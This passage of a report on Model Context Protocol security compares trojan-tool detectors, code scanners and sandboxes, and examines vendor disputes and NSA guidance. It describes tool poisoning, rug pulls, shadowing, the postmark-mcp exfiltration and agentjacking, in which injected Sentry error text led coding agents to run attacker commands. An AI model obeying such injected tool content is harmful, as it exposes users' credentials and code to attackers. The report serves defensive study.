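| Cisco MCP Scanner | Tool descriptions and other metadata | 1.3% | 0.9% | 0.026 |
| GPT-4.1 | Transcript of calls and results | 2.5% | 2.1% | 0.050 |
| Safe-NID, an intrusion detector | Network traffic | 100% | 100% | 0.974 |
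| GPT-4.1 | Network traffic | 85% | 34.4% | 0.908 |
| GPT-5.2 | Network traffic | 73% | 26.7% | 0.838 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Network traffic | 81% | 28.4% | 0.886 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Network traffic | 82% | 26.5% | 0.897 |
| ShieldNet | Network traffic | 99.6% | 2.2% | 0.998 |

None of the scanners or transcript judges scored above 0.051, which was almost inevitable because the researchers designed the trojans' descriptions and results to match those of the benign versions. Snyk had recommended the scanner's predecessor as a precaution after postmark-mcp, while noting that the attack used a backdoor in the code, not a prompt.

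The general-purpose models wrongly flagged 26.5% to 34.4% of benign tools, mostly because they mistook ARP requests for a search of the network for other machines. Computers routinely use these requests to find each other's hardware addresses on a local network. Each model made this mistake on 23% to 28% of the benign tools. A sentence in the prompt explaining ARP requests might have removed much of the gap, but Yuan and colleagues don't report trying one. The models also missed 15% to 27% of the trojans, and they scored close to zero on several kinds of data theft that resemble an agent's normal web requests.

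Yuan and colleagues' headline figures for ShieldNet, an F1 of 0.995 and a false positive rate of 0.8%, count each recording of a tool separately. The table counts a tool as flagged if any of its recordings raised an alarm, which gives each tool more chances of a false alarm. ShieldNet's false positive rate counted this way is 2.2%, which is the figure comparable with the general-purpose models' rates in the table.

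### How a useless detector scored 0.974

Safe-NID flagged every tool, so its alarms carried no information, yet its F1 was higher than that of any general-purpose model. F1, which combines precision and recall, can also be written in terms of true positives ($TP$, trojans flagged), false positives ($FP$, benign tools flagged) and false negatives ($FN$, trojans missed):

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

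Benign tools that a detector correctly leaves alone don't appear in the formula. The comparison used 18,945 trojaned cases and only 992 benign ones, so even flagging all the benign ones costs little:

$$\frac{2 \times 18{,}945}{2 \times 18{,}945 + 992 + 0} \approx 0.974$$

*Balanced accuracy* avoids this problem by averaging the share of trojans flagged and the share of benign tools not flagged. Safe-NID scores 0.5 on this measure, no better than guessing, and ShieldNet scores 0.987.

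Most tools in a real collection would be benign. If one tool in a thousand were trojaned, flagging everything would give an F1 of about 0.002. ShieldNet, with its error rates unchanged, would score about 0.08, because most of its alarms would be false when attacks are that rare.

ShieldNet's results on three attack types it wasn't trained on are more informative. That test had a more even mix of trojaned and benign cases, so flagging everything scored only about 0.55. ShieldNet scored between 0.949 and 0.982.

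### What ShieldNet doesn't cover

ShieldNet has to run on the same machine as the tool. A remote server's code runs elsewhere and can use or forward the data it receives without going through the developer's network connection. Yuan and colleagues also exclude purely local damage, such as deleting files, because it produces no network traffic. Every trojan in their tests acted each time the agent called it, and they leave delayed or conditional attacks to future work.

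It might also have missed postmark-mcp. That package's server contacted Postmark, as a legitimate version would, and the only difference was an extra address in the body of the request. The details Yuan and colleagues list for decrypted web traffic, such as the method, host, path and status, would have been the same. They didn't test this kind of theft. They suggest a list of permitted services for each server to reduce false alarms, but Postmark would have been on that list.

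The test trojans also came from the same process as the training trojans, and 26 of the 29 attack types appeared in both sets. A human attacker's code could look quite different.

### Reading the code before use

The line that postmark-mcp added was in plain view for anyone who read the code. Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MalTool*, tested how well automatic scanners do this. They inserted 13 kinds of malicious behaviour into 5,727 real tools and ran six scanners on them. They also ran the scanners on 1,147 repositories of ordinary tools:

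| Scanner | Missed: sends the tool's inputs out | Missed: sends local files out | Missed: searches for credentials | Benign repositories flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 100% | 99% | 100% | 0% |
| Bandit | 17% | 13% | 5% | 63% |
| Semgrep | 63% | 60% | 61% | 17% |
| Tencent A.I.G | 47% | 49% | 67% | 38% |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | 14% | 20% | 90% | 0.6% |
| AntGroup MCPScan | 66% | 36% | 71% | 36% |
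| Any of the six | 9% | 8% | 4% | 66% |

(The last column combines the rates that Hu and colleagues give for 11 categories of tools.)

VirusTotal, which runs many antivirus programs, missed nearly everything. Bandit caught much more, but it also flagged 63% of the benign repositories. It looks for insecure coding patterns, which are common in benign tools, so it would have flagged many of the malicious tools even before anyone added the malicious code. Hu and colleagues reviewed 200 benign tools that at least one scanner had flagged and found no clearly malicious behaviour.

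Cisco's scanner, which read the tools' code, caught 80% to 86% of the trojans that sent data out, with very few false alarms. In Yuan and colleagues' test, where it examined only the tools' metadata, it caught about 1%. Reading the code makes a large difference for this type of theft, though the scanner still missed 90% of the trojans that searched for credentials.

Hu and colleagues recommend checking whether a tool's code matches its description. A tool described as sending an email to one person would fail if its code also copied in someone else. But tools written in good faith can fail too, because developers change code and forget to update the description. For this reason, *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026), a study of such mismatches, avoids accusing individual maintainers.

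Reviewing the code also gives little assurance about the next version. According to *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, the protocol has no built-in way for a host to verify that a tool's implementation is unchanged since approval. Developers can tell npm to install one exact version, which would have stopped a copy of postmark-mcp 1.0.15 from updating to 1.0.16. This doesn't help if the server is remote or downloads part of its code each time it runs.

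### Running the tool in isolation

Running a suspicious tool in a sandbox, which limits its access to the rest of the machine, can reveal behavior that a scan of the code misses. In *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026), a code scanner gave two malicious JavaScript servers a risk score of 0, while running them in a sandbox gave scores of 65.3 and 60.7. The scores reflect what a server is able to do, such as run commands, so a high score doesn't prove that the server steals data.

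*MCP-SandboxScan* (Tan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that plants marked values in files, environment variables and a tool's arguments, then runs the tool and searches for those values in the text that would go back to the model. Some tools can run in the system's own sandbox, which allows access only to chosen files and variables and blocks the network by default. Others run as ordinary programs and need a separate sandbox for protection.

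The system found 16 of 18 planted problems in 30 test programs and raised no false alarms. Both misses were programs meant to imitate malware contacting its controller, and their output showed no sign of the contact. A trojaned tool can behave the same way, so the system is better at finding a legitimate tool that returns secrets to the model than a trojaned one that sends them to someone else.

Of 100 popular server repositories, only 35 completed a basic automated run, mostly because the others failed to build or start. When Tan and colleagues tested these 35 more thoroughly, 33 ran again and 12 returned planted data. In one case the data came from an environment variable, where a developer might keep a real key. In another, the tool only repeated a made-up argument in an error message, so not all 12 results are vulnerabilities. The tests also don't prove that the other 21 servers are safe.

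Nine of the 33 showed signs of network activity, and four of those had descriptions and other metadata that gave no hint of it. One was a desktop configuration tool that tried to reach an outside host associated with browser support. Tan and colleagues don't suggest that the tool was malicious, and incomplete descriptions may explain such cases.

A developer can also keep a server in a sandbox during normal use and let it contact only the services it needs. This would probably have stopped the fake PostgreSQL package from reporting the machine's name, if the package had also been installed inside the sandbox. It wouldn't have stopped postmark-mcp, which needs access to Postmark to send email.

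## Who is responsible for guarding the boundary?

Sandboxes, description checks and gateways help only if somebody sets them up. Six groups could do so: the maintainers of MCP and its official SDKs, agent framework developers, operators of services such as Sentry, coding agent makers, model developers, and the organisations that use these systems. When researchers reported weaknesses, most of the groups that replied said someone else was responsible for the fix. Their reasons have some merit, but several assume that developers choose servers carefully.

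### Five rejected reports

Before publishing their framework study, Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organisations, which rejected all of them:

| Recipient | Subject of the report | Reason for rejecting it |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainers of MCP's software kit | Rug pulls | Protection comes from the host reviewing tool calls |
| LangChain | Authenticity of data from servers | A library should pass information on exactly as it arrives |
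| LangChain | Arguments that skip the check against a tool's schema | The code works as intended |
| Microsoft, for its AutoGen framework | Tool schemas that change | An attacker would already have to control a server, and AutoGen's documentation describes servers as trusted |
| deepset, for its Haystack framework | Tool poisoning | Connecting a server is a decision to trust it, so users should vet it like any other outside service |

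(AutoGen is a separate project from AG2, the community version in the July tests.)

The kit's maintainers told Shaikh and Montaruli that hosts should guard against rug pulls by reviewing tool calls, since an attacker controls any notification of the change. A hostile server can indeed leave out the announcement it should make when its list of tools changes. But reviewing calls is a weak substitute. In a shadowing attack, the changed description has already influenced the model, and the call under review goes to a trusted tool. The reviewer would have to spot one wrong address, and most of Anthropic's testers failed to refuse even an openly dangerous command. A host could instead detect changes by comparing fingerprints of the tool descriptions, which needs no announcement from the server.

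LangChain replied to the report about data authenticity that a library "is not the appropriate place for any sort of validation". That is reasonable for checks that depend on meaning, because legitimate tool descriptions often include instructions to use another tool, and a library that blocked them would break working applications. This reasoning is much weaker for the schema report, because software can check whether an argument fits its declared type without judging intent. By rejecting duplicate tool names, Pydantic AI blocks some attacks without reading descriptions. LangChain also assumes that the application's author knows which servers will be connected and can add checks for them, but the author may never see servers that users add themselves.

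Microsoft and deepset's argument holds for a company that wrote its servers or audited them. It also partly holds for any local server, which can steal files with its own code without tricking the model. But a hostile remote server has no access to the developer's machine until it uses a poisoned tool description to trick the agent into providing it. Many developers install packages from unverified publishers, so they evidently aren't doing the vetting deepset expects. Even a trusted server can return untrustworthy content, such as the errors that strangers send to Sentry.

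Shaikh and Montaruli conclude that nobody at any layer takes responsibility for the problem. The companies' replies to vulnerability reports support this only in part, because a company can reject a report on the grounds that its software works as designed and still improve the design later. deepset promised to explain the risk in its documentation. But only three of the twelve set-ups in the study had a security policy file, and none of those files mentioned tool descriptions.

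### Sentry's reply to Tenet

Sentry's case is different, because its server was legitimate and its customers had connected it on purpose. Forkast, citing Tenet, reports that Sentry's leadership acknowledged the agentjacking findings on 3 June 2026, the day they arrived, but declined to fix the root cause, which it called "technically not defensible". By 12 June, Forkast adds, Sentry had deployed a filter across its service for one specific string from the attack, which doesn't address the general problem.

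VPNCentral's *Agentjacking Attack Can Trick AI Coding Agents Into Running Hacker-Controlled Code* reports that Sentry left mitigation to the model vendors. Pinggy, a company that sells tunnelling software, says Sentry's reason is that real error messages also contain code, so Sentry can't reliably separate them from malicious ones. This is a good argument against filtering, because an error log has to keep what the failing program reported and a programmer needs to see the exact text.

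However, Sentry can tell which text came from outside without recognising whether it is malicious. In Tenet's test, the false advice reached the agent in a layout that looked identical to Sentry's own. Sentry could return submitted text in a separate field, labelled as external. It's uncertain how much this would help, since Tenet's agents ran the command even after being told to distrust what their tools returned.

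The host can also intervene by asking for confirmation before running an unfamiliar command. Pinggy attributes most of the 15% of attempts that failed to agents that did this, though a busy developer might still approve the command.

Some operators do intend their server to limit the agent. HashiCorp's *Security model for Vault MCP server* lists constraining the model's behaviour and making it auditable among the server's purposes. HashiCorp has reason to be careful, because Vault stores passwords and keys. Its task is probably also easier than Sentry's, because strangers can't normally write to a company's store of secrets.

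### The dispute over starting local servers

MCP's official software kits start a local server by running a command that the host supplies. In April 2026, OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* called this a critical flaw in MCP's design. If an application lets an outsider influence the command, the outsider can run programs on the machine.

OX said the affected software had over 150 million downloads and estimated that up to 200,000 instances were vulnerable. Its researchers ran commands on six live platforms and got a malicious test entry into 9 of 11 MCP registries. OX's page lists ten affected products, three of which had a patch. OX also describes Cursor, Visual Studio Code, Windsurf, Claude Code and Gemini CLI as vulnerable, but only Windsurf could be exploited without any user action.

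OX wanted Anthropic to make the kits run only commands that were declared in advance or on an approved list, a single change that would have protected every project built on them. Anthropic declined. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post critical of the company, reproduces its answer that running the command is "an explicit part of how stdio [standard input and output] MCP servers work" and a "secure default". According to OX, Anthropic holds developers responsible for cleaning any input that reaches the command.

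Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* takes the same position. A malicious local server can run any code because the host has started it, so the software development kits don't try to protect the host from it. Anyone who wants to restrict a local server's privileges has to do so separately.

Flyingpenguin also describes responses from other projects. The maintainers of FastMCP, a library for building servers, didn't consider the behaviour a vulnerability. Google treated it as a known issue in Gemini CLI, with no fix. LangChain held the application's author responsible, but Shaikh and Montaruli had interpreted LangChain's replies to them as leaving validation to model developers.

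When OX contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026, the company had already given MCP to the Linux Foundation's fund. But the same maintainers still ran the project, so the transfer doesn't explain the refusal.

Anthropic's argument is sound when developers choose the command themselves, because they asked for it to be run. The danger is in applications that take the command from someone else. Smimite, who used OX's advisory to audit an MCP server, also considers the finding narrower than its headline. Still, ten products had related vulnerabilities, so a safer default in the shared kit would probably prevent some of these mistakes. It wouldn't prevent all of them, since one product on OX's list had a list of approved commands and OX bypassed it.

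### What the specification requires

Shaikh and Montaruli write that the specification leaves security "implementation-defined", but they cite the first version, from November 2024. The current specification and the project's security guidance contain definite duties. "Must" marks a requirement, while "should" marks a recommendation that an implementer can have reasons to skip. The main duties that bear on data exposure and injection are:

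| | Must | Should |
|---|---|---|
| Server | Validate inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls, sanitise outputs, and accept only tokens issued for it | Tie any identifier for stored data to the user it belongs to |
| Host | Treat a tool's behaviour labels as untrusted unless the server is trusted. Before one-click set-up of a local server, show the whole command and get approval | Let a person refuse calls, show arguments before sending them, check results before the model reads them, log tool use, and run local servers in a sandbox |

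The Model Context Protocol places most of its mandatory requirements on servers. These work when an honest server has careless code, but in a tool-poisoning attack the server belongs to the attacker, who will ignore the requirements. The host could check what the server sends, but nearly all of the protocol's relevant rules for hosts are recommendations. Neither the protocol's page on tools nor its security guidance requires a host to check tool descriptions for instructions or to notice when the descriptions change.

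The duty to sanitise outputs is also vague, because the tools page doesn't define how much sanitising is enough. A server can remove hidden control characters from a bug report, but it can't reliably detect whether a sentence in the report is an instruction to an agent.

The duty to get approval for local servers is more specific, and anyone who read the dialog would see a suspicious command. But the duty covers one-click set-up, so a host could comply and still start a server that an injected instruction had added to a configuration file.

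The previous version, Model Context Protocol (2025), included the principle that users must consent to and understand all data access, but it acknowledged that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". A server cannot verify that the host asked the user for consent.

Shaikh and Montaruli want the specification to require a field that separates descriptions from instructions, and to make hosts compare fingerprints of descriptions. A hostile server would fill in the field falsely, but the fingerprints don't depend on the server's honesty, so they seem the better requirement. The Model Context Protocol project has a security group, and other groups are working on server identity and on *interceptors*, which the security group regards as the main place to enforce security decisions while an agent is running. The project leaves hardening guides for particular hosts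 to the companies that make those hosts.

### Agents and models without guarantees

That leaves much of the responsibility with the makers of coding agents. Their software, the MCP host, seems the best place for most of the missing checks because it handles every MCP call and shell command before it runs. A check there would protect even a developer who had never heard of tool poisoning.

Model developers supply most of today's resistance to prompt injection, but Shaikh and Montaruli point out that no model provider offers a service agreement covering injection. Injection success rates varied widely across the models they tested, and any update could change a model's rate. Eight of the 18 model identifiers they used had no date, so the same name may later refer to a different version. A company that picks a model for its low rate should therefore pin the version where it can and test again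 after an update.

### What official guidance asks of companies

The US National Security Agency (NSA) puts most of the work on the organisations that build and deploy MCP systems. NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (May 2026) concludes that MCP's security depends on "implementation discipline rather than protocol guarantees". It recommends that organisations choose maintained servers, keep an inventory of them, scan the network for unapproved ones, and log every tool call with its exact parameters and the identities involved. The NSA also advises inspecting each tool's output before passing it on, but warns that security proxies designed for MCP are still immature and should be used with caution.

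The guidance refers to the November 2025 version of MCP, so its advice about stolen session identifiers concerns a feature that the July version removed. Some of the risk remains, because servers now return identifiers for stored data as ordinary text, and a server that doesn't check who presents an identifier could give one person's data to a stranger.

OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common web vulnerabilities, has published a Top 10 for MCP, with tool poisoning as its third entry. The list helps companies check for risks they have overlooked, while the NSA's guidance mostly covers controls. mcp.directory's *MCP Security 2026* recommends using a checklist alongside the Top 10. It attributes every serious MCP vulnerability to implementation choices, configuration defaults or misplaced trust, never to the message format. The protocol's maintainers can still be responsible, since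 they choose some of the defaults.

The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, asks more of the protocol's maintainers. Its March paper gives deployment advice but also recommends changes to the protocol, and the group was working with Anthropic and the maintainers on its proposals. A company deploying agents this month can't wait for a later specification, so in practice it has to follow something like the NSA's advice.

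### Limits that still work when monitoring fails

The NSA's advice includes several limits on what an agent can reach. Their value is easiest to see by splitting the expected loss from an attack into three factors:

$$\text{expected loss} = P(\text{agent obeys}) \times P(\text{no check stops it} \mid \text{agent obeys}) \times \text{loss within reach}$$

Better models reduce the first probability, and monitoring reduces the second. An attacker who can try every day may eventually get past both, but still can't take data that the agent can't access.

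Narrow credentials limit access most directly. The NSA criticises the GitHub MCP server for acting with the user's blanket access to public and private repositories. Invariant Labs' attack relied on that access. Model Context Protocol's security guidance suggests starting with a few low-risk permissions and requesting more when a task needs them. It also warns that a stolen broad token exposes unrelated data, and that revoking the token interrupts everything that uses it.

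Narrow tokens can interrupt a developer's work. A developer who moves between five repositories may need several tokens, and a search across all five will fail with a token for one. Each new permission can mean another consent screen, so the guidance recommends requesting closely related permissions together. However, if a server doesn't specify which permissions it needs, the guidance is for the host to request every permission the server lists, which works against keeping tokens narrow. Hosts should also keep earlier permissions when they request new ones, so a token that starts narrow can become broad over a long project.

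Read-only access prevents an agent from deleting records or writing stolen data into them. The credential or the database has to enforce it. MCP lets a server's author label a tool as read-only, but Model Context Protocol (2026) describes this label as a hint that doesn't guarantee how the tool behaves. An unlabelled tool counts as potentially destructive, which is a sensible default. Even when read-only access is enforced, the agent can still read a secret and send it out through another tool.

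With a read-only connection, the agent can find the faulty database record and read the bug report, but it can't correct the record or close the report. The developer has to make those changes by hand or switch to a second connection with write access. This is a minor inconvenience when investigating errors, but during a day of database migrations, most people would probably leave the write connection on.

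To limit where data can go, the NSA recommends sending outgoing traffic through a proxy that permits only chosen addresses and kinds of request, or using data loss prevention software. In agentjacking, such a proxy could have stopped the package from sending credentials to an unknown server if the agent's shell also had to use it. It wouldn't have helped in the GitHub attack, because the data left in a pull request on a permitted site. Distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones on the same site generally requires decrypting the traffic, which creates privacy problems.

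Coding agents often need to reach new addresses for packages, documentation and test services, so a strict allowlist breaks builds until somebody updates it. A large company can have a security team maintain the list, but a developer working alone has to maintain it as well as the code, and will be tempted to allow every address after a few failed installations.

Keeping private data apart from untrusted text removes one of the combinations that make injection dangerous. The NSA suggests grouping tools into zones, with those that handle public data separate from those that handle sensitive data. For a coding agent, one session could read public bug reports without access to private code, while another works on private code without reading anything from outside.

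The NSA also prefers a local server for private data, because the data then doesn't have to go to a remote server's operator. But a local server needs a sandbox, and the NSA recommends isolating each tool with the operating system's controls. Somebody has to work out which files and connections each tool needs, and do so again when an update changes them.

Separation burdens a developer the most, because fixing a bug reported by a stranger requires both the report and the private code. The developer can read the report and write a short task for the private session, but this loses much of the convenience of connecting the tracker. It would be quicker to have the public session summarize the report, but the summary could carry an attacker's instructions into the private session, so the NSA's advice to treat every output as untrusted would apply to it too.
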